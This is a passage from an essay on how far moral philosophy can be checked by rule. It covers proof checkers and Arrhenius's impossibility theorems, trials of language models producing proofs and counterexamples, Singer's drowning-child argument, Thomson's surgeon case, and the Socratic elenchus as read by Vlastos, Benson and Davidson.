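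Lavanya Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) applies similar methods to Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. Singh wrote a program that tests whether a rule passes, and checked its verdicts against examples from the literature on Kant. A person still has to describe the action and supply the relevant facts. Philosophers have disputed how to describe actions since Kant's time, because different descriptions of the same lie can produce different verdicts.

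### Mistakes in the part that rules can check

Checking by rule works only if somebody does it carefully. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote a formal argument for the existence of God. Parent and Benzmüller report that nobody noticed an inconsistency in its axioms until 2013, when an automated prover found one. Inconsistent axioms imply every statement, including that God does not exist.

Population ethics has a similar case. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius developed Parfit's problem into six impossibility theorems, proofs that several individually attractive conditions cannot all hold. He published the sixth in 2009 and again in 2011. In April 2016 Teruji Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, pointed out a mistake in its proof.

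The theorem concerns adding people to an existing background population. Arrhenius claimed that its conditions imply that one background population has an alarming feature: adding any number of terrible lives to it, however bad, along with enough lives barely worth living, would be better than adding any number of excellent lives. Thomas showed that the conditions imply something slightly weaker, because the background population may have to vary with the number and badness of the terrible lives.

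Thomas repaired the proof and judged the weaker conclusion nearly as repugnant as the original, so the error mattered little. But it was the sort of error that can be found by applying rules, and it was still there seven years after the theorem first appeared. Thomas calls Arrhenius's notation and proofs formidable, which may partly explain why. The repaired versions of all six proofs fit into twelve pages.

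The theorems also assume that a finite number of small steps in welfare connects excellent lives to lives barely worth living. One condition of Arrhenius's first theorem is that a population at any good level of welfare is no better than some larger population one level lower. Without this assumption, applying the condition repeatedly to a population with excellent lives would not reach one with lives barely worth living. Thomas compares the size of a step to the welfare a person gets from one gram of chocolate, and notes that several of the conditions are plausible partly because the steps are so small.

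Arrhenius held that he could make this assumption without loss of generality. Elliott Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021) explains that all six theorems depend on it and that it is open to doubt. Some philosophers think that certain goods, such as deep friendship, are worth more than any quantity of minor pleasures. If they are right, there may be no finite series of small steps from the best lives to the barely good ones, and all the attractive conditions could be satisfied at once. Thornley avoids this problem with amended theorems about choices with uncertain outcomes, which do not need the assumption.

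Writing the theorems out for a proof checker would have exposed the gap in the sixth proof and forced Arrhenius to list the assumption about small steps among the premises. Neither problem required anyone to find a new moral intuition, but readers would still have had to decide whether to believe the assumption.

Proof checkers don't remove every source of error, because the other tools people build around them can contain mistakes. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), a study of Gödel's argument for God, checks every theorem in both Isabelle and Lean. Its author developed much of the material with Claude, including a separate program for analysing the proofs. That program needed several corrections, five of them prompted by an outside reader's reviews, and some changed its verdicts.

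### Three impossibility proofs by Claude

If moral philosophers can make progress by proving theorems, AI models might be able to help them. In a quick test of this, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asked Claude for new impossibility proofs in three sessions, with different guidance each time. The contributor only briefly checked the results for errors.

The first proof was meant to show that people cannot escape Arrhenius's result by dividing their confidence among several moral theories. The contributor found it somewhat interesting but intuitively obvious. The second concerned theories that value both total welfare and relief for the people with the most severe complaints. Claude argued that any such theory either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale. This result followed entirely from the definition of relieving complaints, and the part about total welfare was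 irrelevant. The third concerned five conditions on how an AI system should behave, and the contributor dismissed it as a trivial special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970.

A commenter who knew the field noticed that the first proof introduced an axiom called Agreement and never used it. Claude wrote that the axiom played almost no role, then that it closed an escape route, and finally that the result held without it. The commenter also noticed that another of Claude's population ethics proofs had an axiom about populations that differ by no more than some fixed amount, which is true of any two populations.

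The commenter had to ask which Claude model had produced the proofs, and guessed that it had not used extended thinking. One informal trial of an unnamed model is poor evidence about what current systems can do, particularly after the mathematical results of 2026. Software could have caught the unused axiom, because a proof assistant can report which axioms a proof uses. But a valid theorem that uses all its premises may still not be worth attention. The contributor was disappointed with all three proofs mainly for this reason, and judging that took some knowledge of the subject.

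### Whether mathematical axioms are any different

A defender of ethics can point out that mathematics also rests on unproven premises. Lean checks that a theorem follows from axioms, but it doesn't prove the axioms. It may therefore seem unfair to fault moral arguments for resting on premises that people simply accept.

Mathematicians do have reasons for their axioms. In "What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?", Gödel wrote that the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". He also wrote that mathematicians could accept an axiom for its consequences, for example if it gives much simpler proofs of results they can verify without it. Penelope Maddy's "Believing the Axioms" (1988) calls the first kind of reason intrinsic and the second extrinsic, and shows how much set theorists rely on both.

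Moral premises can have both kinds of support. Premise 1 of the Mere Addition argument seems true to many people as soon as they understand it, and transitivity also lets them rank outcomes consistently. Reversal then means rejecting a premise for an extrinsic reason, and it happens in mathematics too. The axiom of choice implies that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Some mathematicians rejected the axiom for this reason, but most kept it and accepted the result.

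So the logic is the same, but disputes about premises matter much less in mathematics. The product of 83 and 97 would still be 8,051 if everyone gave up the axiom of choice, and Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would still work. Mathematicians can agree on a great many results before they reach an axiom that any of them doubts. In the Mere Addition argument, people reach a disputed premise at the first step. Gödel's second kind of reason is also harder to find in ethics. He had in mind consequences that mathematicians can confirm independently, whereas people usually test a moral premise's consequences by whether they seem right.

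Justin Clarke-Doane's *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) argues that mathematical axioms are no more provable or self-evident than moral principles, and that mathematicians disagree about them more than outsiders suppose. In his view, the important difference is what people can do about such disagreements. In geometry, the parallel postulate is true of flat space and false of curved space, so nobody has to choose between the two systems. Mathematicians can likewise treat rival axioms of set theory as true of different kinds of sets.

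People who need to act can't settle a moral disagreement this way. Dickens repeats an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves about two highly regarded ways of helping the world's poor. Malaria nets save children's lives, which makes the population larger, while family planning makes it smaller. Suppose a donor learns that nets are better according to one consistent set of moral axioms and family planning is better according to another. She still has to decide where to send her money. Clarke-Doane argues that this practical question remains even after we know everything that is true in each system.

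### Leaving the costs to others

According to a view defended in *Synthese* in 2025, moral philosophers contribute valid arguments and leave other people to weigh the drawbacks of each position. The Mere Addition argument fits this view well because it shows that four appealing claims cannot all be true, and everyone who cares about future generations can rely on that result whatever their moral views. If philosophers claimed no more than this, their disagreements about the Repugnant Conclusion would not count against their expertise.

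The work of finding an inconsistent set of claims overlaps with the work of weighing them, though. Someone could write down any number of inconsistent sets. Parfit's is worth knowing about because each claim in it is hard to give up, and he had to judge that for himself before he had anything to offer. People weighing the claims also need to know what each choice commits them to. Someone who rejects premise 1 because average welfare falls might change her mind on learning that a simple average view can favour adding a few people in torment over adding many people with good lives. If a thousand people are at 10, adding one person at −100 gives an average of about 9.9, while adding a thousand people at 9 gives 9.5. She might never have thought of this case herself, though she can quickly check the arithmetic.

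## Counterexamples and contradictions in moral belief

The arithmetic shows that a simple average view ranks adding one person in torment above adding a thousand people with good lives, but this refutes the view only if that ranking is wrong. A moral counterexample always requires both that a principle implies a verdict on some case and that the verdict is false.

### The surgeon and the five patients

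A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up, and he declines to give up his life for them. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, asks whether the surgeon may cut him up anyway. The case threatens the principle that people should always do whatever saves the most lives:

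1. If the principle is true, the surgeon ought to kill the young man.
2. The surgeon ought not to kill him.
3. So the principle is false.

Line 1 can be checked by rule. The principle covers every situation, and in this one operating saves five people while not operating saves only one. Someone who thinks the operation would be fine can confirm this as easily as someone who finds it monstrous.

No rule like this exists for line 2. Thomson reports that everybody she asked said the surgeon may not operate, but even agreement this strong shows only what people think. A few philosophers would dispute the verdict. The blog post *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* objects to giving moral weight to the difference between doing and allowing harm, because it doesn't matter in the right way to the people who might be harmed. A patient who dies of heart failure loses as much as the young man would if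 the surgeon killed him. Someone who finds this convincing might keep the principle and accept the killing, and no calculation would show that she was mistaken.

In arithmetic both checks are calculations. Suppose the claim is that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero upwards. This holds for n from 0 to 39. Substituting 40 shows that the claim implies that 1,681 is prime, and multiplying 41 by 41 shows that it isn't. The Jacobian counterexample was harder to find, but checking it also took only calculation.

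Even the first check is mechanical only when the principle is clearly worded. Thomson changes the story so that the five patients are dying because the surgeon carelessly gave them a harmful chemical. If they die, the surgeon will have killed five people, whereas operating would kill only one. Thomson thinks the principle that killing five is worse than killing one is false if it implies that the surgeon should operate, and true if it doesn't. She prefers the second option, because knowing which of two acts is worse does not settle which of them is permissible.

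Utilitarians often challenge the first check in the original case too. They point out that if surgeons did this, people would avoid hospitals and more would die. That is a good reply about real hospitals, but critics can stipulate that nobody will ever find out.

The second check can also give a different result for the same case. Thomson also challenged the principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die, which Philippa Foot had used to explain why the surgeon may not operate. Thomson imagined a bystander who can throw a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto one. The principle implies that the bystander may not throw it. Thomson thought the bystander may, though she called this her own feeling and did not report unanimous agreement. In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), she concluded that the bystander may not, so she no longer had a counterexample, even though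 the principle's implication was the same.

Ordinary people respond to the surgeon case. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people online to judge a series of short stories, which included the surgeon case for only some of them. Participants then rated how much they agreed that, when lives are at stake, people should use "whatever means necessary" to rescue as many as possible. Those who had judged the surgeon case agreed less, and the difference remained about six hours later. In a second experiment, some people first rated the statement after the delay, and the surgeon case lowered their ratings too, although only about a third of participants returned for the later session.

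Nobody pointed out the conflict to the participants, so at least some of them probably noticed it on their own. But Horne and colleagues concede that some may not have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person. Those participants may have learned from the surgeon case what the statement meant, without giving up anything they had believed.

### The drowning child

Some moral arguments compare two cases instead of testing a principle on one. The most famous comes from Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, which he wrote while refugees in East Bengal were dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care. His main argument has three premises:

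1. Suffering and death from these causes are very bad.
2. People ought to prevent very bad things when they can do so without giving up anything morally significant.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving away money that they would otherwise spend on clothes they don't need, and this would not cost them anything morally significant.
4. So they ought to give the money away.

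Singer also defends a stronger version of premise 2, under which people should prevent bad things unless doing so means sacrificing something of comparable moral importance. That could require them to keep giving until giving more would hurt them as much as it would help someone else. He needs only the weaker version to conclude that buying the clothes is wrong.

To illustrate premise 2, he imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. Many readers agree but also think that they do nothing wrong when they buy new clothes instead of giving to famine relief. These two verdicts do not contradict each other as they stand, because they are about different cases, a point that Norbert Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, makes about such arguments in general. The contradiction appears when the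 reader holds four beliefs:

- **A.** It is wrong to leave the child in the pond.
- **B.** It is not wrong to leave a distant child to starve.
- **C.** There is no morally relevant difference between the two acts.
- **D.** If there is no morally relevant difference between two acts, they are either both wrong or both not wrong.

C and D imply that the two acts are either both wrong or both not wrong. A then implies that both are wrong, which contradicts B. Any three of the four beliefs are consistent.

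Hardly anyone gives up A, and D is little more than the principle that people should treat like cases alike, so most of the debate is about C. Like the claim that a school has no clash-free timetable, C has to hold for every possibility. One relevant difference would refute it, but showing that a dozen differences are irrelevant doesn't prove it.

Distance is an obvious candidate. Singer replies that anyone who accepts a principle of impartiality cannot discount people merely for being far away. He grants that distance once made it hard for donors to tell what people needed or to get it to them, but he thinks relief workers on the spot had largely solved that problem by 1971.

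Another candidate is the number of people who could help. Singer imagines other people at the pond who have also seen the child and are doing nothing, and he thinks it absurd that their inaction would make him less obliged to help. He also considers the argument that he need give only £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much, and he has no reason to give more than the others. Singer points out that the premise is about what would happen if everyone gave, while the conclusion is about a world in which they don't. Anyone can confirm this error by checking the logic, but readers have to rely on their own reactions to decide whether the bystanders matter.

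A *Study Guide* to the essay, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, lists three more possible differences: salience, emergencies and repeatability. The child in the pond is in plain view, which seems to explain why people react more strongly without showing that they have a stronger duty. Drowning is also a sudden emergency, while poverty is permanent. One can test whether that matters by imagining a town where a child falls into the pond every day. Most people would still think it wrong to walk past today's child.

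The same town makes repeatability look more serious. One rescue ruins a set of clothes, but a person who made daily rescues for a lifetime could lose their job and most of what they own, and there is always another distant child whom a donation could help. Premise 2 doesn't make clear whether to count only the sacrifice involved in the next donation or the total from all of them. If the total counts, a person could be allowed to stop giving at some point. That would limit how much Singer's readers have to give, but it would not excuse those who have given nothing. Singer accepts that, as the world is, his argument requires people to work full time to relieve great suffering.

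### Consistency in everyday moral thinking

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think people often reason like this without help from philosophers. Their main example, which Paulo repeats, comes from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. The mother admired him, but she knew the Nazis would murder her family if they found him, and she concluded that the family had to hand him over. Her son Marius then asked what she would want another family to do if he were in Jan's position. The family saw no relevant difference between the two young men and decided to save Jan.

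In Campbell and Kumar's model, this kind of reasoning has five steps:

1. A person has quick, intuitive reactions to two cases.
2. Slower, deliberate thought notices that the cases are alike but the reactions differ. It may suggest a difference that would justify this, and the person's intuition then accepts or rejects it.
3. If intuition rejects the difference, the person feels the inconsistency and wants to remove it.
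4. The person either revises the less tenable reaction or looks for another difference.
5. New cases test the new difference, and the process starts again.

People find the comparison through deliberate thought, but they judge by intuition whether a proposed difference matters. Someone checking the mother's reasoning would therefore have to consult their own intuitions about strangers and sons. Campbell notes that the mother could have replied that a family in Oslo should hand Marius over too, which would have been just as consistent.

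Sometimes the proposed difference is a factual claim that evidence can disprove. Kumar and Campbell (2023), in *Precis of A Better Ape*, suggest that this happened during the British campaign against slavery. Many white people in Britain had thought Africans less intelligent and worse in character, and eyewitness reports and the speeches of former slaves changed their minds. In the dispute about distance, by contrast, both sides agree that Bengal is far from London and disagree only about whether that matters.

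How often people reason this way is less certain. Rehren and Blunden (2024) found in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that Kumar and Campbell base their claim on three papers. All three report that people's verdicts on trolley cases depend on the order in which they read the cases, but none was designed to study consistency reasoning. The experiments by Horne and colleagues are more relevant, but they tested a verdict against a principle, not against another verdict.

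### Finding a contradiction and checking one

Logicians can say exactly what is easy about checking a contradiction. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about individuals, their properties and their relations, with symbols for words such as "not", "if", "all" and "some". Let p be the act of leaving the child in the pond and d the act of leaving the distant child. W(x) means that x is wrong, and R(x, y) means that x and y differ in a morally relevant way. The four beliefs are then:

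| Belief | Formula |
|---|---|
| A | W(p) |
| B | ¬W(d) |
| C | ¬R(p, d) |
| D | ∀x∀y (¬R(x, y) → (W(x) ↔ W(y))) |

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∀ means "for all", → means "if … then", and ↔ means "if and only if". The contradiction takes four lines to derive:

1. ¬R(p, d) → (W(p) ↔ W(d)), from D, with p for x and d for y
2. W(p) ↔ W(d), from C and line 1
3. W(d), from A and line 2
4. W(d) and ¬W(d), from line 3 and B

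Each line of the derivation follows by a fixed rule, so a checker doesn't need any views about charity. In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that every contradictory set of first-order statements has a finite derivation of this kind, which serves as a certificate that the beliefs clash.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved results which imply that no procedure can determine, for every finite set of first-order statements, whether it is consistent. A computer can work through all possible derivations, and if the statements contradict each other, it will eventually find a derivation that proves it. If they are consistent, it will search for ever without ruling out a contradiction in the next derivation. *The Search for Counterexamples in Human Reasoning* (Neth and Johnson-Laird, 1999) raises a similar problem for theories of how people recognise invalid arguments, because a person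 who has failed to find a derivation can never be certain of having looked everywhere.

We can still show that some sets of statements are consistent by describing a situation in which every statement in the set is true. A logic textbook chapter, UT Austin's *Counterexamples*, explains that a single interpretation that makes a claim true is enough to show that the claim is not a contradiction. Similarly, Isabelle found three possible worlds that satisfied the claims in the Mere Addition argument without transitivity. But no method always finds such a situation when one exists.

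Consistency is easier to check when the beliefs contain only a fixed list of simple statements joined by words like "and", "or" and "not", because a computer can then always settle the question. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes using this technique to select moral dilemmas for training a language model. Another model took conflicts between duties from four classic books and translated each into formulas. A program called a solver then tested whether the situation allowed someone to fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed. The solver could not test whether the formulas matched the stories, or whether the characters had those duties.

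Finding a contradiction can take much longer than checking it. A set of 20 beliefs has 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, any of which might contain a contradiction. Someone who compared the beliefs two at a time would check 190 pairs and still miss a contradiction like Singer's, which needs four beliefs. There are 4,845 groups of four. A computer can test all the beliefs together, since a contradiction in any group makes the whole set contradictory. But people have thousands of beliefs and can think about only a few at once. Many people have also never put a belief like C into words.

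It therefore takes Singer's readers a minute to check a conflict they might never have noticed. They still have to confirm that the four sentences express what they believe, and a hasty reader could agree to C without thinking about repeatability.

### The Counterexample Game

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested how well language models produce counterexamples and how far people agree about them. The experiment began with a simple definition for each of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for a friend. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another copy or a different model repaired the definition, and the process repeated. In one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds at a time, for a total of 6,000 rounds. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for 10 rounds at a time,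 for a total of 1,200. Developers have since released much stronger models.

Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples, all from the first half of its games. On average they rejected 68%, while Opus rejected 40% of the same examples. In 96 of the 108 cases where a human and Opus disagreed, the human rejected the counterexample. Opus also judged larger samples by itself, and rejected 64% of the counterexamples from its own games and about 80% of those from the mixed games.

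The five humans also often disagreed with each other. Any two of them gave the same verdict on between 57% and 78% of the examples, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 for pairs of humans and was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. The judges were responding to something in the examples, but they agreed far less than five people would about whether 1,681 is prime.

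Some examples failed the first check, on what the definition implies. One definition of "neighbour" required close proximity, and a model objected that a farming family's nearest neighbour might live two miles away. All the judges rejected this because two miles can count as close in the countryside. Other disputes were about the second check. Opus thought children's make-believe without fixed rules was a game, but four of the five humans did not. A third example, a mother telling her child "You left the milk out again", divided the humans partly because the definition of "accuse" was ambiguous. One asked whether the definition required the act to be wrong or only required the speaker to say it was.

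The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, but their accuracy ratings were only slightly higher after two rounds and did not improve after that. Opus was the only judge of accuracy. Valid counterexamples became rarer, and repairs tended to add lists of exceptions. No humans played the game under the same conditions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better.

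The concepts include some that people use in moral judgements, such as lying, cheating, forgiving, consenting and accusing, and some that have nothing to do with ethics, such as "sandwich" and "weed". Opus accepted 52% of its counterexamples to definitions of forgiving, but only 15% of those to definitions of cheating. Even with a perfect definition of lying, people would still need to work out when lying is wrong, and the experiment did not test principles about that.

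### Which belief to give up

If A, B, C and D cannot all be true, at least one of them is false. The derivation rules out only one of the sixteen possible combinations of true and false, the one in which all four are true. It leaves the other fifteen, including the one in which Singer is right and B is the only false belief.

The same limit applies to people who are not fully certain of anything. As with the survey answers about the Repugnant Conclusion, arithmetic can show that they are too confident overall, but not which belief they should doubt more. Socrates similarly left the people he refuted to choose which belief to doubt.

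When a principle conflicts with a verdict on a case, some philosophers recommend keeping the principle by default, and others recommend keeping the verdict. Lerner and Leslie (2013) argue against favouring principles, citing evidence that people readily accept false generalisations. Many will agree that all ducks lay eggs, although male ducks don't. If people accept moral principles as carelessly, a principle that seems obvious may have exceptions they overlooked. This is a reason to be suspicious of principles, but it doesn't show that verdicts on cases are reliable.

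The order in which people consider two cases can also affect which verdict they revise. Rehren and Blunden describe a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which people judged two ways of saving five lives that each led to one death. In one, the agent killed someone through direct physical contact, such as a push, and in the other, the person died as a side effect of an action such as throwing a switch. People were more likely to judge the two alike if they read about the push first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that professional philosophers are prone to such effects too.

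Singer describes the refugees in Bengal before the pond, but people who retell his argument often start with the pond. Someone can check whether the order influenced her by going through the cases again in reverse. If she now wants to give up a different belief, she has learned that her first choice was less secure than it felt, but not which choice was right.

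## Socratic questioning and Plato's theory of recollection

Socrates, who died in 399 BC, made a practice of finding contradictions in other people's beliefs. He wrote nothing, so we know his method mainly from the dialogues of his follower Plato. Scholars call it the elenchus, after a Greek word for refutation. Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, describes its usual form:

1. Socrates asks a question, often for the definition of a moral concept, and the other person gives an answer, p.
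2. Socrates asks more questions, and the person gives further answers, q, r and s.
3. Socrates shows that q, r and s together imply that p is false.
4. So p, q, r and s cannot all be true.

The other person may then revise p, try a new answer, admit to being stuck or leave angrily. By Benson's count, Socrates examines 21 people who have some claim to wisdom. None of them proves wise, and only seven come to accept their ignorance.

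### The refutation of Polus

One of the best-known examples is in Plato's *Gorgias* (1925, trans. W. R. M. Lamb). Polus, a teacher of rhetoric, describes Archelaus, who became ruler of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old half-brother. Polus agrees that this was unjust but thinks Archelaus is happy. Socrates replies that doing wrong is worse than suffering it and that everyone, including Polus, believes this, but Polus says nobody does.

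As a note to an online excerpt from Plato's *Gorgias* explains, the argument is about what harms the person who acts. Polus already accepts that injustice is morally bad. He could name any number of Athenians who share his view of Archelaus, but Socrates isn't interested in a vote. He says he will call only one witness, Polus himself, and gets him to agree to four claims:

- **p.** Suffering wrong is worse for a person than doing wrong.
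- **q.** Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
- **r.** If one thing is more shameful than another, it is more painful, or worse, or both.
- **s.** Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.

From q and r, doing wrong is more painful than suffering it, or worse, or both. By s, doing wrong isn't more painful, so it must be worse, which contradicts p. Plato has Polus concede that nobody would choose to do wrong, "by this argument at least".

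These steps are easy to check, provided the words keep the same meaning throughout. Gregory Vlastos, whose work shaped the modern debate about the elenchus, thought they do not. According to the blog post *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (2005), he objected that "painful" leaves open who feels the pain. Socrates arrives at r by considering things like beautiful bodies, which please the people who look at them. By analogy, a shameful act should pain onlookers. To establish s, however, Socrates asks whether wrongdoers feel more pain than their victims. Polus reasonably says no, but he might have answered differently about onlookers.

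According to the blog post, Vlastos's objection has a good answer, but scholars still disagree about whether the argument is a fallacy. The word "worse" raises a similar difficulty. Polus could have said that wrongdoing is shameful because it is bad for the victim and the city, and still held that it was good for Archelaus.

Callicles, who has been listening, objects to q instead. He thinks Polus agreed that doing wrong is more shameful only because he was embarrassed to say what he really thought. Callicles distinguishes what is shameful by convention from what is shameful by nature, and says that by nature suffering wrong is both worse and more shameful. Someone who agrees with him can give up q and keep p, and the derivation gives no reason not to.

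### Vlastos's problem

After this exchange, Socrates says that he spoke the truth and that doing wrong really is worse than suffering it. In "The Socratic Elenchus" (1983), Vlastos asked how Socrates could think he had proved this. Socrates had shown only that Polus's thesis is inconsistent with certain other premises, and he had given no reason to accept those premises beyond Polus's agreement. Yet on Vlastos's account, as *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020) summarises it, Socrates claims to prove a moral thesis false with a single argument.

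Socrates knew that people who find a contradiction in their claims must still choose which claim to give up. *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* (Potter, 1993) cites a conversation in which the sophist Protagoras agrees that each thing has only one opposite and that wisdom and temperance are distinct. Socrates shows that these claims conflict and asks which one they should give up. He then concludes that wisdom and temperance are the same, without explaining why they should keep the claim about opposites.

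Vlastos's solution was that Socrates relied on two assumptions:

- **A.** Anyone who has a false moral belief also has, at the same time, true beliefs that entail its negation.
- **B.** Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent at any given time.

Together, A and B imply that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. If one were false, then by A he would also hold true beliefs that entail its negation, so his beliefs would be inconsistent, contrary to B. He could therefore use his own beliefs to decide which of Polus's to reject.

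The *Gorgias* contains some evidence for both assumptions. Socrates warns Callicles that unless he can refute the view that escaping punishment for wrongdoing is the greatest of evils, he will be in discord with himself all his life. The warning would be odd unless Callicles already had beliefs that supported the view. Later, Socrates says that reasons of "steel and adamant" hold his conclusions in place. He adds that he does not know how the matter stands, but everyone he has met who said otherwise ended up looking ridiculous. Vlastos took this record as Socrates' evidence for B.

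If A were true, ethics would have a remarkable generator–verifier gap. A skilled questioner could expose anyone's false moral belief using only that person's other beliefs. As with Singer's argument, the person could quickly check the conflict between their beliefs, even if it took a long search to find.

People would still have to choose which belief to give up, though, and someone who felt surer of p than of s could reject s instead. A guarantees only that people who keep removing contradictions until none are left will end up with true beliefs.

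Potter's main objection is that even this may fail. Suppose q is the only true belief Polus has that leads to Socrates' conclusion, and he takes Callicles' advice and drops it. He may now be consistent but wrong, which A rules out. So A can be true only if people have some true beliefs they can't give up, however hard they try. Socrates could prevent the mistake by telling Polus which belief to keep, but Socrates would need to know that his own beliefs were consistent. His evidence for that came from surviving many arguments, so he did not have it when he began.

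Potter considers whether agreement could help, since Socrates tells Callicles that what they agree on would be true if Callicles is knowledgeable, well disposed and frank. Perhaps people should never discard a belief that such a partner shares. But two people can make the same mistake, and everyone has discarded beliefs before the conversation starts, so a partner may already have discarded the one they need.

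A is also very hard to test. A tester would have to look among a person's beliefs for true ones that contradict their false moral beliefs, which requires knowing which moral beliefs are true. In *The Strangeness of Socrates*, a London Review of Books review of Vlastos's book on Socrates, Terence Irwin describes more modest assumptions that would make sense of the method. They are that people start with fairly reasonable beliefs, answer honestly, and reach more reasonable views under questioning. He notes that it is hard to decide whether these assumptions are plausible.

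### Refuting the person instead of the belief

Benson denies that Socrates needs either A or B. On his reading, the elenchus does not establish that any single answer is false. Socrates requires only that Polus believe q, r and s, and Polus believes p too, so Socrates has no grounds for trusting three of these beliefs over the fourth.

Socrates can still conclude that Polus lacks the wisdom he claims, because on Benson's account Socrates thinks that people who know a subject have beliefs about it that fit together. This matches the story Socrates tells at his trial. The oracle at Delphi had declared that nobody was wiser than him, and he set out to refute it by finding someone wiser. He questioned politicians, poets and craftsmen, and found that they all thought they knew things they did not. A contradiction in their beliefs was enough to show this, even if he could not tell which belief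 was wrong.

Benson's reading explains why Socrates professes ignorance so often. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that he is searching along with the others and does not speak from knowledge. The reading fits less well with his announcement to Polus that doing wrong really is worse than suffering it. Socrates may have had other reasons for that belief, or he may have thought that although a single refutation proves little, repeated refutations prove more. Benson attributes a view like the second to Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith.

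If Benson is right, the elenchus is better for testing experts than for testing moral claims. Someone unsure whether to trust a confident adviser could question him as Socrates questioned Polus, without knowing the answers herself. If he contradicted himself, she would have a reason not to defer to him, but he could also have terrible values and still answer consistently.

### Davidson on consistency and truth

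The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought Vlastos had found something important about philosophy in general. Davidson's essay *Plato's Philosopher* describes two things philosophers might hope to do. They could remove confusions and conflicts from the beliefs people already have, or they could look for truths that do not depend on those beliefs.

Davidson finds it unsatisfactory to correct beliefs either by removing contradictions or by looking for independent truths. Someone who removes a contradiction may throw out the true belief and keep the false one, and so know less than before. If she looks for independent truths instead, she can only recognise them by her own standards. Davidson suggests that Plato tried several more ambitious methods in his middle period, lost faith in them, and returned to a refined elenchus as a way to reach truth through consistency.

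This can work only if people already have enough true beliefs. Davidson argued that they do in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983). He held that an interpreter can understand a speaker only by assuming that she is right about most things. If a stranger says a word whenever a rabbit runs past, we can take it to mean "rabbit" only by supposing that she generally recognises rabbits. If nearly all of someone's beliefs were false, we could not understand her well enough to say what she believed.

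Davidson's argument is most convincing for beliefs about visible things such as rabbits, because the interpreter can see what the speaker is talking about. It is less clear how many moral beliefs an interpreter must share with someone to understand what that person means by "wrong". Socrates and Callicles disagree about a great deal, yet they seem to understand each other well. A is also a claim about every false moral belief, while Davidson's argument is only about most beliefs of all kinds. A person could be right about most things and still hold a false moral belief that conflicts with none of their true ones.

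Davidson also remarks on Socrates's rule that people must say what they really believe. Socrates is angry when Protagoras offers to grant a premise for the sake of argument. The rule makes little sense as logic, because claims can be inconsistent whether or not anyone believes them. But if the true beliefs that will correct Polus are somewhere in Polus's own mind, answers he doesn't believe will not help Socrates find them.

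### Meno's paradox

Davidson's worry about recognising truths is an old one. Plato's *Meno* (1924), also in Lamb's translation, is about what virtue is and whether people can teach it. Meno, a young aristocrat, offers several definitions of virtue, and Socrates refutes them all. Meno complains that Socrates is like a torpedo fish, which numbs anyone who touches it. When Socrates proposes that they look for the answer together, Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he doesn't know at all what it is, and which of the many things he doesn't know he will look for. Meno then asks, if Socrates did find it, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?"

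Socrates restates Meno's challenge as a dilemma: people can't look for what they know, because they already have it, or for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for. This version leaves out Meno's last question, which is about recognition. Someone might find the answer by luck or get it from a friend or a book, but they still have to recognize that it is right.

In many searches, it is easy to recognise the answer once we find it. Mayo-Wilson (2017), in *Plato's Theory of Recollection*, imagines an eighteenth-century pirate looking for a cure for scurvy. The pirate gives some of his crew sea water and others limes, and sees who gets better. He can identify the cure this way because he already knows what a cure would do. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, gives the example of lost keys, which we recognise because we know what keys are. Ebrey adds that someone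 looking for a geometric proof knows what the proof has to establish and what counts as proving it.

Ebrey argues that definitions of virtue are different because of the demands Socrates makes earlier in the dialogue. A definition has to pick out one thing that all virtues share and explain why they are virtues. Socrates also holds that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know its parts, such as justice, before knowing what virtue is. That removes every clue that might have helped someone recognise the right definition. It is like having to fetch a nephew's favourite toy without knowing anything about his tastes or what the toy looks like.

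### The slave's lesson

To persuade Meno that inquiry is possible, Socrates calls over one of Meno's slaves, who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet, which has an area of 4 square feet, and asks the slave how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be.

| Side | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 feet | 4 square feet | The original square |
| 4 feet | 16 square feet | The slave's first guess, twice as large as it should be |
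| 3 feet | 9 square feet | His second guess, 1 square foot too large |
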